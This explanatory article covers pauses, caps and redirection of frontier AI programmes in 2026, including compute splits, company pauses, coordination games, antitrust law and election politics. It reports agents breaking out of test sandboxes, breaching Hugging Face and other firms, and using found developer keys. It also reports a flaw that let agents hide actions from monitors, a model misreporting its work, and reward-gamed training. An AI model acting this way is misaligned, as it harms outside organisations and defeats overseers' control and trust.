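# Winding down or redirecting frontier AI capability programmes under political change

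## What a frontier AI programme consists of, and what it means to wind one down

A frontier AI developer is a company or public body that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The best-resourced in 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Each runs a capability programme, meaning the people, computing power, data, methods and money it devotes to making more capable models. Winding down such a programme can mean slowing it, stopping it or turning its resources to another purpose. Lawmakers, the developers' own staff and some of their chief executives have asked for one or another of these, often using the same words for different things. A programme also consists of several kinds of work running at once, often on the same chips, so a measure that stops one kind may leave the rest untouched.

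### How developers make and use a frontier model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Work on it begins with pretraining, in which computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that this can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*.

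Post-training then shapes the pretrained model's behaviour and skills. In one form, people score the model's answers, and further training favours the kind that score well. In another, the model attempts problems with clearly right and wrong solutions, and training reinforces whatever worked. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models* that Pachocki considers post-training especially important for recent "reasoning" models and doubts that it is really separate from pretraining.

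The developer also uses its models in its own research. Models now write most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The extreme form of this is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human involvement.

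Inference means running a finished model to produce answers or actions, and it brings in the revenue. Many customers pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that the model reads or writes (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*).

What a halt would affect depends heavily on how computing power is divided among a programme's activities. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs behind its released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for about 23% and 12% of this spending, respectively. Their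 share of the computation performed is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to keep chips less busy than large runs do.

The share of computing that goes to serving customers varies more. OpenAI used about half its computing power in 2025 for research and training and half for inference, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the company's prospectus that, in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing went to serving paying customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. Demand exceeded Anthropic's supply of chips in that period, which partly explains the split.

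### What can stop, what can move and what cannot be undone

An operator can save a copy of the half-trained model, stop the chips within minutes and resume training later. Stopping the chips also immediately reduces their large power draw. OpenAI's computers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI compares to the use of about 1.5 million American homes.

New funding for an AI programme can stop quickly, but money already promised is much harder to withdraw, so the bills continue after the chips are switched off. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, and Anthropic can leave most of its large contracts only after a default, a breach or a missed delivery. The exception is its deal with SpaceXAI, which either side can end on 90 days' notice once the initial periods run out in early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware.

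Chips and staff can both move to other work. Anthropic runs its computing power as one pool for all purposes, so it can quickly move chips from training to serving customers and back again. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that partner companies operate some inference capacity, which the developer may be unable to reassign to research. An owner can also move or delete data, though others can collect much of it again from the original sources.

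Winding down a programme cannot undo the spread of its methods or weights. A method that has leaked or been published stays known. Denain and Wu list the ways laggards learn from the frontier: publications, rumour, training on a leading model's answers, studying its behaviour, or finding out that something is possible. Whoever learns what works can skip much of the experimentation, which makes up most of the cost. Weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 eventually withdrew it after users found that it could produce child sexual abuse material, but it still circulates widely, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. A halt today would therefore leave all openly released models available. The best of them trailed the closed frontier by only about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*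 (2026).

It would also leave most of the hardware running. Epoch AI estimates that the leading American developers together probably used under half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

### Six kinds of action

A hypothetical laboratory with 100 units of computing power gives 60 to experiments and internal use, 10 to one large training run and 30 to customers. The customer share is close to Anthropic's. The training run uses a seventh of the 70 units that go to research, which is within the range that Denain and Wu found.

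| Action | Meaning | In the imagined laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | A temporary stop to some defined part of the programme | The training run's 10 units stop until a set date or condition; the other 90 carry on |
| Pacing | Deliberately slowing the rate at which capability rises, without stopping it | All 100 units stay busy, but researchers wait some weeks before using each new model |
| Cap | A fixed limit, on computing power or measured capability, that work may approach but not pass | The training run goes ahead and ends at the agreed size or score |
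| Redirection | Moving staff, computing power or money to another purpose within the same organisation | 30 of the 60 experimental units go to safety research |
| Conversion | Lasting adaptation of a facility, firm or stock of equipment to a different product or mission | The laboratory gives up training for good and all 100 units serve customers |
| Termination | A permanent end to the programme, with its assets disposed of | Leases end, staff leave, and the owner sells, surrenders or destroys the weights |

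A pause in the strict sense covers less than the word suggests. Anthropic made one in late 2026, when it postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. In the imagined laboratory, the same decision idles a tenth of the chips. If the laboratory uses those 10 units for experiments, it may end the pause with better methods, and its next model may be late but stronger.

More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that asks the US government to back international work on tools for slowing automated AI research. It does not ask for a stop, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Some signatories have doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred planning to panicking. Scripps News'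 *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a small working example of pacing, Anthropic's new rule that 14 days must pass before a newly trained model helps with research on its successors.

A cap needs something to measure. The usual candidate is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). In November 2026 Pachocki proposed common limits based partly on perplexity instead. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th token of a test text, given the tokens before it, then over *N* tokens

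L = −(1/N) · Σ ln *p*ᵢ, and perplexity = e^L.

Lower values mean better prediction. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that L was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know which ones and has not proposed that range as the limit. Post-training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured at pretraining, so the imagined laboratory could stop its training run at the cap and use its other 60 units to keep improving the model. In his essay, Pachocki therefore asks for several measures together.

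Redirection and conversion differ in how easily they reverse. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff, and is moving more than 100 others, to security, monitoring and alignment (the effort to make a model's behaviour match what people intend). All of these staff could move back. SpaceX has partly converted its programme by renting out some of its data-centre capacity. But Epoch AI names Anthropic and Google among the tenants, so equipment that leaves one capability programme can end up in another.

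### What counts as political change

Four different things go under this name, and each gives different people the power to act.

The most ordinary kind of political change is a new legislative majority or a new government under the same constitution. It can pass laws, set budgets and appoint regulators, within the limits that courts and opponents impose. For example, The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported that the Democrats' victories in the US midterm elections of November 2026 brought in a Congress more inclined to regulate AI, facing a president, Donald Trump, who opposes broad restrictions. A change of regime replaces the rules that determine who governs. A new regime may disown its predecessor's programmes and contracts, or seize them.

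A shift in public opinion changes what politicians, investors and employees are willing to do with the powers they have, but gives nobody a new legal power. A shock, such as an accident, can set off any of the other three or act on its own by frightening the people in charge of a programme. A series of such shocks occurred in 2026.

### The agent incidents of 2026

An AI agent is a model that operates software itself to carry out a task over many steps. Developers test how well agents can attack computer systems, normally inside a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. In 2026, agents from four developers entered systems belonging to others after escaping the sandbox or starting the test with an open internet connection.

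The most serious case was the breach of Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared AI models. About 700 OpenAI agents took part between 8 and 13 July while working on ExploitGym, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, they coordinated by using an internal store of software packages as a message board, and eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. OpenAI's explanation, as summarised by The Decoder, is that the models were fixated on solving the test. They used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and concluded that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

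Others came to light in the following weeks:

- Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 security tests and disclosed on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations, the earliest case dating from April. From one it took credentials and a database, as Gallagher, Manson and Robertson reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*. It later found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.
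- Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test run by an outside firm, Irregular.
- Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, after a newspaper asked about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.
- OpenAI said in late September that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. At the Department of Education they used developer keys they had found, though they gathered only public data, Arab News reported. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them.

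People disagree about how alarming these incidents are. ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky* argues that the agents did what their operators had set them to do, and that the lesson is to check configurations. That fits the cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all traced them to test environments left open to the internet. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because its agents found a way through an existing barrier. The number of incidents is also uncertain. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, though OpenAI says it has found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face incident. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times and missed warnings before the July attack (YAC News,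 *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). These allegations are unproven, although OpenAI has conceded that early signs could have prompted a faster response.

### Reasons for and against winding down

Among the reasons for winding down, the incidents bear most directly on loss of control. Proponents argue that if developers cannot reliably confine today's agents, they should not build stronger ones, especially by having AI build them. Pachocki expects that AI could drive fundamental advances in training as early as 2027, faster than researchers learn to monitor the results. A second worry is misuse by people. Transformer noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all warned that their models are close to being able to help novices make biological weapons. Users can also easily strip the safeguards from any model whose weights are public.

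Many who share these worries want to slow or pause frontier development rather than end it. According to R&D World, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that everyone would be better off if a slowdown or temporary pause at the frontier were an available choice. A delay helps if safety work advances faster than capability while it lasts, but does little if both simply resume six weeks later.

The first argument against stopping is that benefits in medicine, science, defence and other fields would come late or never. In defence, for example, Hugging Face could not rely on an American model for its forensic work after the July breach and used a Chinese open-weight one instead, according to Gallagher and colleagues. A halt could also concentrate power. If it covers new models but not existing ones, today's strongest systems stay with their present owners, and whoever enforces the halt gains a say over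 much of the world's computing. Control is already concentrated at Anthropic, where seven co-founders direct 50.1% of the votes on key corporate matters, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. People who favour winding down can cite the same figure, since continued growth would put more capability under those seven.

Developers most often object that their rivals would carry on. Amodei wants the industry to slow down, but he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first. He says American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese companies. If so, a leading developer can pause for six weeks on its own without losing its lead, but it would probably lose that lead if it paused for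 a year, unless its competitors stopped too.

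## Pauses and slowdowns that laboratories impose on themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their own work more than once in 2026 without waiting for a law or treaty. Each stop was narrower than the pause in training that the press usually described, and much capability work continued.

| Developer and start | What stopped | For how long | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, about 20 July | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Two weeks | Other research, as each workload met new security rules |
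| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Anthropic, about August | The riskier practice tasks used to train unreleased models | Several weeks | Other reinforcement learning |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days | Work on less capable models |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January | Smaller-scale research and product releases |

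### OpenAI's two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the company's first pause on 18 August, but the pause seems to have begun about four weeks earlier. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research systems, the company shut down a software service that training depends on and then restored it with heavy restrictions, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The two-week pause came in the period that followed and applied to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, on the newest models meant for release. Some chips kept running even for this work, and most of the reinforcement learning between 20 July and 6 August on models of the class of Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, served to test the new safeguards.

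Another restriction came on 7 August, when early tests suggested that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. From then on Astra could run only in OpenAI's most secure research environments. Over the next week the number of chips doing reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The number working on other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. If Astra had *A* chips beforehand and the other models had *B*, then

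0.85 × 0.592 × *A* = 0.172 × *B*, so *B* ≈ 2.9 × *A*.

Of every 100 chips used for this kind of training, about 25 had been training Astra and 75 other models. A week later, about 10 were training Astra and 87 other models. OpenAI concluded that researchers will find another use for the computing power that a new rule frees up. A pause that covers one model therefore does little to reduce the total effort unless it also restricts how the freed chips are used.

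According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest run on 28 August, and by 1 September only some smaller experimental runs were still waiting to restart. The monitoring stayed in place, and it uses about a fifth as much computing power as the inference it covers. The two-week pause took up less than 4% of a year, so the monitoring may well cost OpenAI more.

The second pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It was broader than the first. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), it covered training, evaluation and tool-using inference for all of OpenAI's most capable models. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded by exploiting previously unknown flaws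 in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. OpenAI fixed the problems the agents found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Its models now train without internet access.

OpenAI disclosed the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, it had not told the public that the pause was over. The day before the disclosure, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published findings from a pilot review earlier in the year. The review had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not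 checked the fixes.

During that pause, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests the model sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Shelving a release differs from pausing research, because customers don't get the model but the developer keeps the weights and everything it learned in making them. Two months later OpenAI published a chart of its pretraining results that already included a GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model.

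### Anthropic's freeze, its staff moves and the delay to January

Anthropic began slowing down earlier and more quietly. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on one model after noticing that the model was learning to please an imagined reviewer. By that spring it was producing reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model trains, faster than it could vet them, and some rewarded cheating. In April it froze all changes to these environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

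The same spring, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and stopped developing most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described these moves together with the response to the summer's incidents, but the moves came first. After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended the riskier training environments for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by 31 August.

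The delay that Dario Amodei announced on 30 November is the only one of these measures to postpone a pretraining run. He said that no incident had prompted it. The dozens of staff Anthropic had already moved to safety and security came mainly from the reinforcement-learning, pretraining and inference teams, according to Mathur, and the larger group now following them includes some senior technical leaders. Anthropic has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. But Amodei admits in the notes to his essay that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, though by no means all of it, as UA.News reported in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

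Anthropic requires a 14-day wait before a new model may help with research on its successors. Security, alignment and safety work is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. If a developer trains a new frontier model every four months, 14 days is about an eighth of the cycle, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would be half to three-quarters. Either wait would delay research by less than its full length, because researchers could still use the previous model and would lose only the new model's advantage over it.

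Outsiders can check little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and that the company decides what counts as capability research and what counts as exempt safety research. Headlines also made the delay seem newer than it was, since Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. The blogger accepts that the delay is real because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

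### What six weeks is worth

Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one scale, has been rising by about 15 points a year. At that rate, a six-week delay amounts to roughly 1.7 points (15 × 6/52). That is about a tenth of the 17-point gap on the index between GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026).

The other trend is in the length of task that a model can complete, measured by the time the task would take a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time at roughly four months. A six-week delay is about 0.35 of a doubling, so it would reduce the task length reached by a given date by a factor of about 1.27 (2^0.35). If Anthropic's models would otherwise have managed ten-hour tasks by that date, they would instead manage tasks of just under eight hours.

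Both figures assume that all progress stops for six weeks, but laboratories continue post-training existing models and running experiments that will improve the delayed model. However, if each model helps to build the next, delaying one also delays its successors.

Investors did not treat the delay as much of a loss. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, however, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise. Anthropic gave up more earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months.

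### Limits that several developers would share

If one company's delay is worth a point or two on an index, a delay shared by the whole industry would be worth more, because no company could use it to overtake another. "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from employees, called for government help in making that possible. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both their companies endorsed it within hours, according to Fortune (2026). The letter is unlikely to have prompted OpenAI's first pause, although some in the industry credited it with the pauses. OpenAI shut down its training service on the day it discovered what its agents had done, and the letter was itself a response to such incidents.

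Signatories have not agreed on how to set the pace. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means laboratories taking as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On that view, a condition for lifting a limit matters more than an end date.

Under Pachocki's proposal of 22 November, developers would agree on a level of capability and stay below it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. One candidate milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He would use perplexity, together with other measurements, to locate the capability level. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally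 likely tokens.

OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.91 for GPT-4. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), Pachocki reported that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged once the logarithm fell below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems. He expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.

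Perplexity has one clear advantage over a compute threshold because it reflects improvements in pretraining methods. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of computation, so a model trained within a fixed compute limit can still be much stronger than last year's.

Perplexity does not capture improvements from post-training, though, which is a serious weakness. Pachocki conceded this for models that reason at length, as Mint's *Explained* noted. In thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's own chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A 2023 agreement among developers to go no further than slightly below GPT-4's perplexity would have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

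Comparing developers is also difficult. Each splits text into tokens differently, and the score is an average per token. If a model has a total log-loss of 800 on a passage of 1,000 tokens, its score is 0.80. Another model that predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 900 tokens scores 0.89. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, but the developers would still need a common test text. OpenAI's test text is private code that it is unlikely to give to competitors. A developer close to a ceiling would also have reason to look worse than it is, for example by choosing a text that is hard to predict.

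Pachocki left open the milestone, how to measure it and who would verify it, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed him. On 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may become. Such a limit would need a measure of intelligence that still worked far above the human level, and perplexity may not be one. Nobody knows the lowest value it can reach, and as models approach that floor, ever smaller changes in the score will correspond to larger gains in ability.

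*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out a procedure for AI developers to pause work together. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work. They study the danger, put precautions in place and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions of the procedure. Developers might pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, share an auditor whose finding against one would require all of them to pause, or pause because the law requires it.

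In July 2026, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found incidents and then paused its cybersecurity tests. No agreement required the search or the pause, and neither was planned in advance. But both depended on OpenAI disclosing the breach, and Google disclosed its own incidents in September only after a newspaper asked.

The closest thing to a signed agreement is the accord that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, reached with President Trump at the White House on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These measures provide oversight but do not limit capability. Altman has since suggested that a discussion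 of perplexity could further the accord's aim of common safety standards.

### The antitrust problem

Competition law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back products. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include agreements to slow research. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the American carmakers over an alleged agreement to delay pollution-control devices, and the carmakers settled.

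Safety is a weak defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheaply built, dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. Developers who defended a joint pause by saying that racing is dangerous would make a similar claim.

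Some forms of cooperation carry much less antitrust risk than others. A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement with its competitors. Companies may also petition the government together, which covers most of what "Pacing the Frontier" does. Courts usually weigh the benefits of common safety standards against the harm to competition. A shared ceiling on capability, or a shared date before which nobody trains, looks more like an agreement to restrict output, which carries the most risk. Altman's hope that the field will agree on common limits points in this direction.

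Encouragement from the White House would not by itself give laboratories antitrust immunity for a joint pause. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme gave the oil companies no immunity. Congress could grant an exemption. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervises, though nobody has tried this for a pause in AI research. If the law ordered every developer to pause, there would be no agreement between competitors to challenge. Anthropic seems to have had the antitrust problem in mind when it called in August for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

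### Does a lone pause only hand over the lead?

The argument against pausing alone has four premises:

1. Rivals are so close behind that the pause costs the developer its lead.
2. They will not slow down in response.
3. They are less careful than the developer that paused.
4. Whoever is in front has the most influence over how safely AI develops.

If all four hold, a lone pause makes the world more dangerous, by putting a less careful company in charge of the frontier.

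The gap between rivals matters only relative to the length of the pause, and six weeks is shorter than a gap of a few months. People in the industry do take the danger of being overtaken seriously. In August, while OpenAI was holding Astra back, one commentator argued that Anthropic would probably reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) first unless it also committed to a pause, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

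The record of 2026 is mixed on whether rivals respond. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. That release must have been in preparation long before the pause, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a rival's pause if it had time to decide.

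Each developer can believe that the others are less careful and continue its work for that reason, but at most one of them can be right. Four developers had incidents in 2026, so those incidents give outsiders little basis for judging which developer is the most careful.

Amodei's own account of how Anthropic influences other companies weakens the argument that it must be ahead to do so. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. As thezvi points out, a company can do that from second place. It needs to be an attractive employer and a credible competitor.

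The argument also leaves out what a developer gains from pausing. While paused, OpenAI found and closed several routes out of its own systems in 11 days. Such a pause can be worthwhile even if no rival follows, because the developer would otherwise face lawsuits and lose customers after the next breach.

A longer pause, by contrast, depends a good deal on what developers would do if they could trust one another. In the table, A and B are two developers, and higher numbers are better for A. B's payoffs mirror A's.

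| Choices | A's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 4 |
| A continues, B pauses | 4 | 3 |
| Both continue | 1 | 1 |
| A pauses, B continues | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by continuing whether or not B stops. Continuing gets A 4 rather than 3 if B stops, and 1 rather than 0 if B continues. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by stopping. Letting A watch B's data centres wouldn't help, because A would still want to continue after seeing that B had stopped. Only a penalty for continuing or a reward for stopping can change the outcome.

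In the assurance game, A prefers to pause if B does. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B pauses. Pausing is worth 4*p* to A, and continuing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. So A should pause when *p* is above one half, and reliable information about B may be enough to persuade A to pause.

The condition gets harder to meet as the number of rivals grows. Suppose A has four rivals that decide independently, and the pause fails if any of them carries on. Then *p*⁴ must exceed one half, so A needs to be about 84% confident that each rival will pause.

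In June, Anthropic said it would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. A developer in an assurance game would say the same. The post called this a pledge that never has to be kept, because at least one rival will always refuse. By November, Amodei was calling a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and suspects that he would not. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic would rather everyone continued than everyone paused, so it faces no dilemma about a full pause, and better verification would not change its mind. Anthropic does say it wants the whole industry to develop more slowly, and the assurance game seems a fair description of that case.

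### Two moratoria in biology and a withdrawn pledge

Biologists have twice stopped their own research and had other laboratories follow. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, about the new technique of joining DNA from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. For experiments with other animal DNA, they asked only for caution.

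As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. The deferral lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, but that a few experiments should still wait. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the field, turned this approach into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants.

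The second case began in January 2012, after two teams had made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible between ferrets. In *Pause on Avian Flu Transmission Research*, 39 researchers led by Ron Fouchier announced a 60-day halt to work that might make the virus spread more easily among mammals. They continued to study strains found in nature. The pause lasted a year because governments needed time to set conditions for the research. When the researchers ended it in January 2013, they asked laboratories in countries that had not yet set conditions, including the United States, to keep waiting. Both teams had published their results during the pause, so their methods spread even though new experiments were on hold.

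These cases show that a voluntary halt can hold across national borders and outlast its original term. But halting was easier for these researchers than it is for AI developers. They were few and knew one another, they depended on public funders who could cut them off, and while they waited they lost some priority over rivals but no revenue. Berg made much the same comparison in *Nature* in 2008, when he wrote that most scientists in his field had worked in public institutions in the 1970s and could speak freely, whereas many now worked for companies. Both halts were also narrow, like the AI pauses of 2026, and left molecular biologists and flu researchers with plenty of other experiments to do.

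Anthropic's history shows how commercial competition can weaken a promise of this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause the training of more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In effect, the company had accepted the argument against pausing alone.

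Nine months later Anthropic delayed pretraining anyway, with rivals close behind and no pledge requiring it. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January. Without a pledge that sets the conditions, nobody outside the company has a say in what would satisfy him.

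## Ordering a halt by law: powers, limits and compensation

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave the Democrats majorities in both houses of the Congress that meets in January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Many of the winners had campaigned against the AI industry's data centres, and some want a law to stop frontier training. Such a law would bind every developer, including those that would refuse to join a voluntary pause. But President Trump opposes one, and the Democratic majorities are too small to override a veto.

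### What the voters rejected

In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, as Nazzaro and Frazin reported in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. About three-quarters would oppose a new one in their community. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. The measures included an outright ban on construction in Ohio, a 180-day moratorium in Maine and a ban on one type of battery storage in Kansas.

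Most of this opposition is to the data centres themselves. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, reported in Talking Points Memo, respondents explained their views in their own words. Some 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Still, opposition to data centres and distrust of AI go together. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) found that most voters think AI does more harm than good, and that those voters oppose having a data centre nearby. But a second CBS News exit-poll analysis (2026) found that the economy and Trump mattered more to the result. The election is good evidence that voters want to stop construction near their homes, but weaker evidence that they want to stop AI research.

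A halt to construction can also be incomplete. Before the election, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, announced that the state would issue no new permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that some permits were still going out, and the state had to shut down the automatic system that issued them. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had said his pause was "in name only" and promised her own moratorium.

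### Votes, vetoes and executive orders

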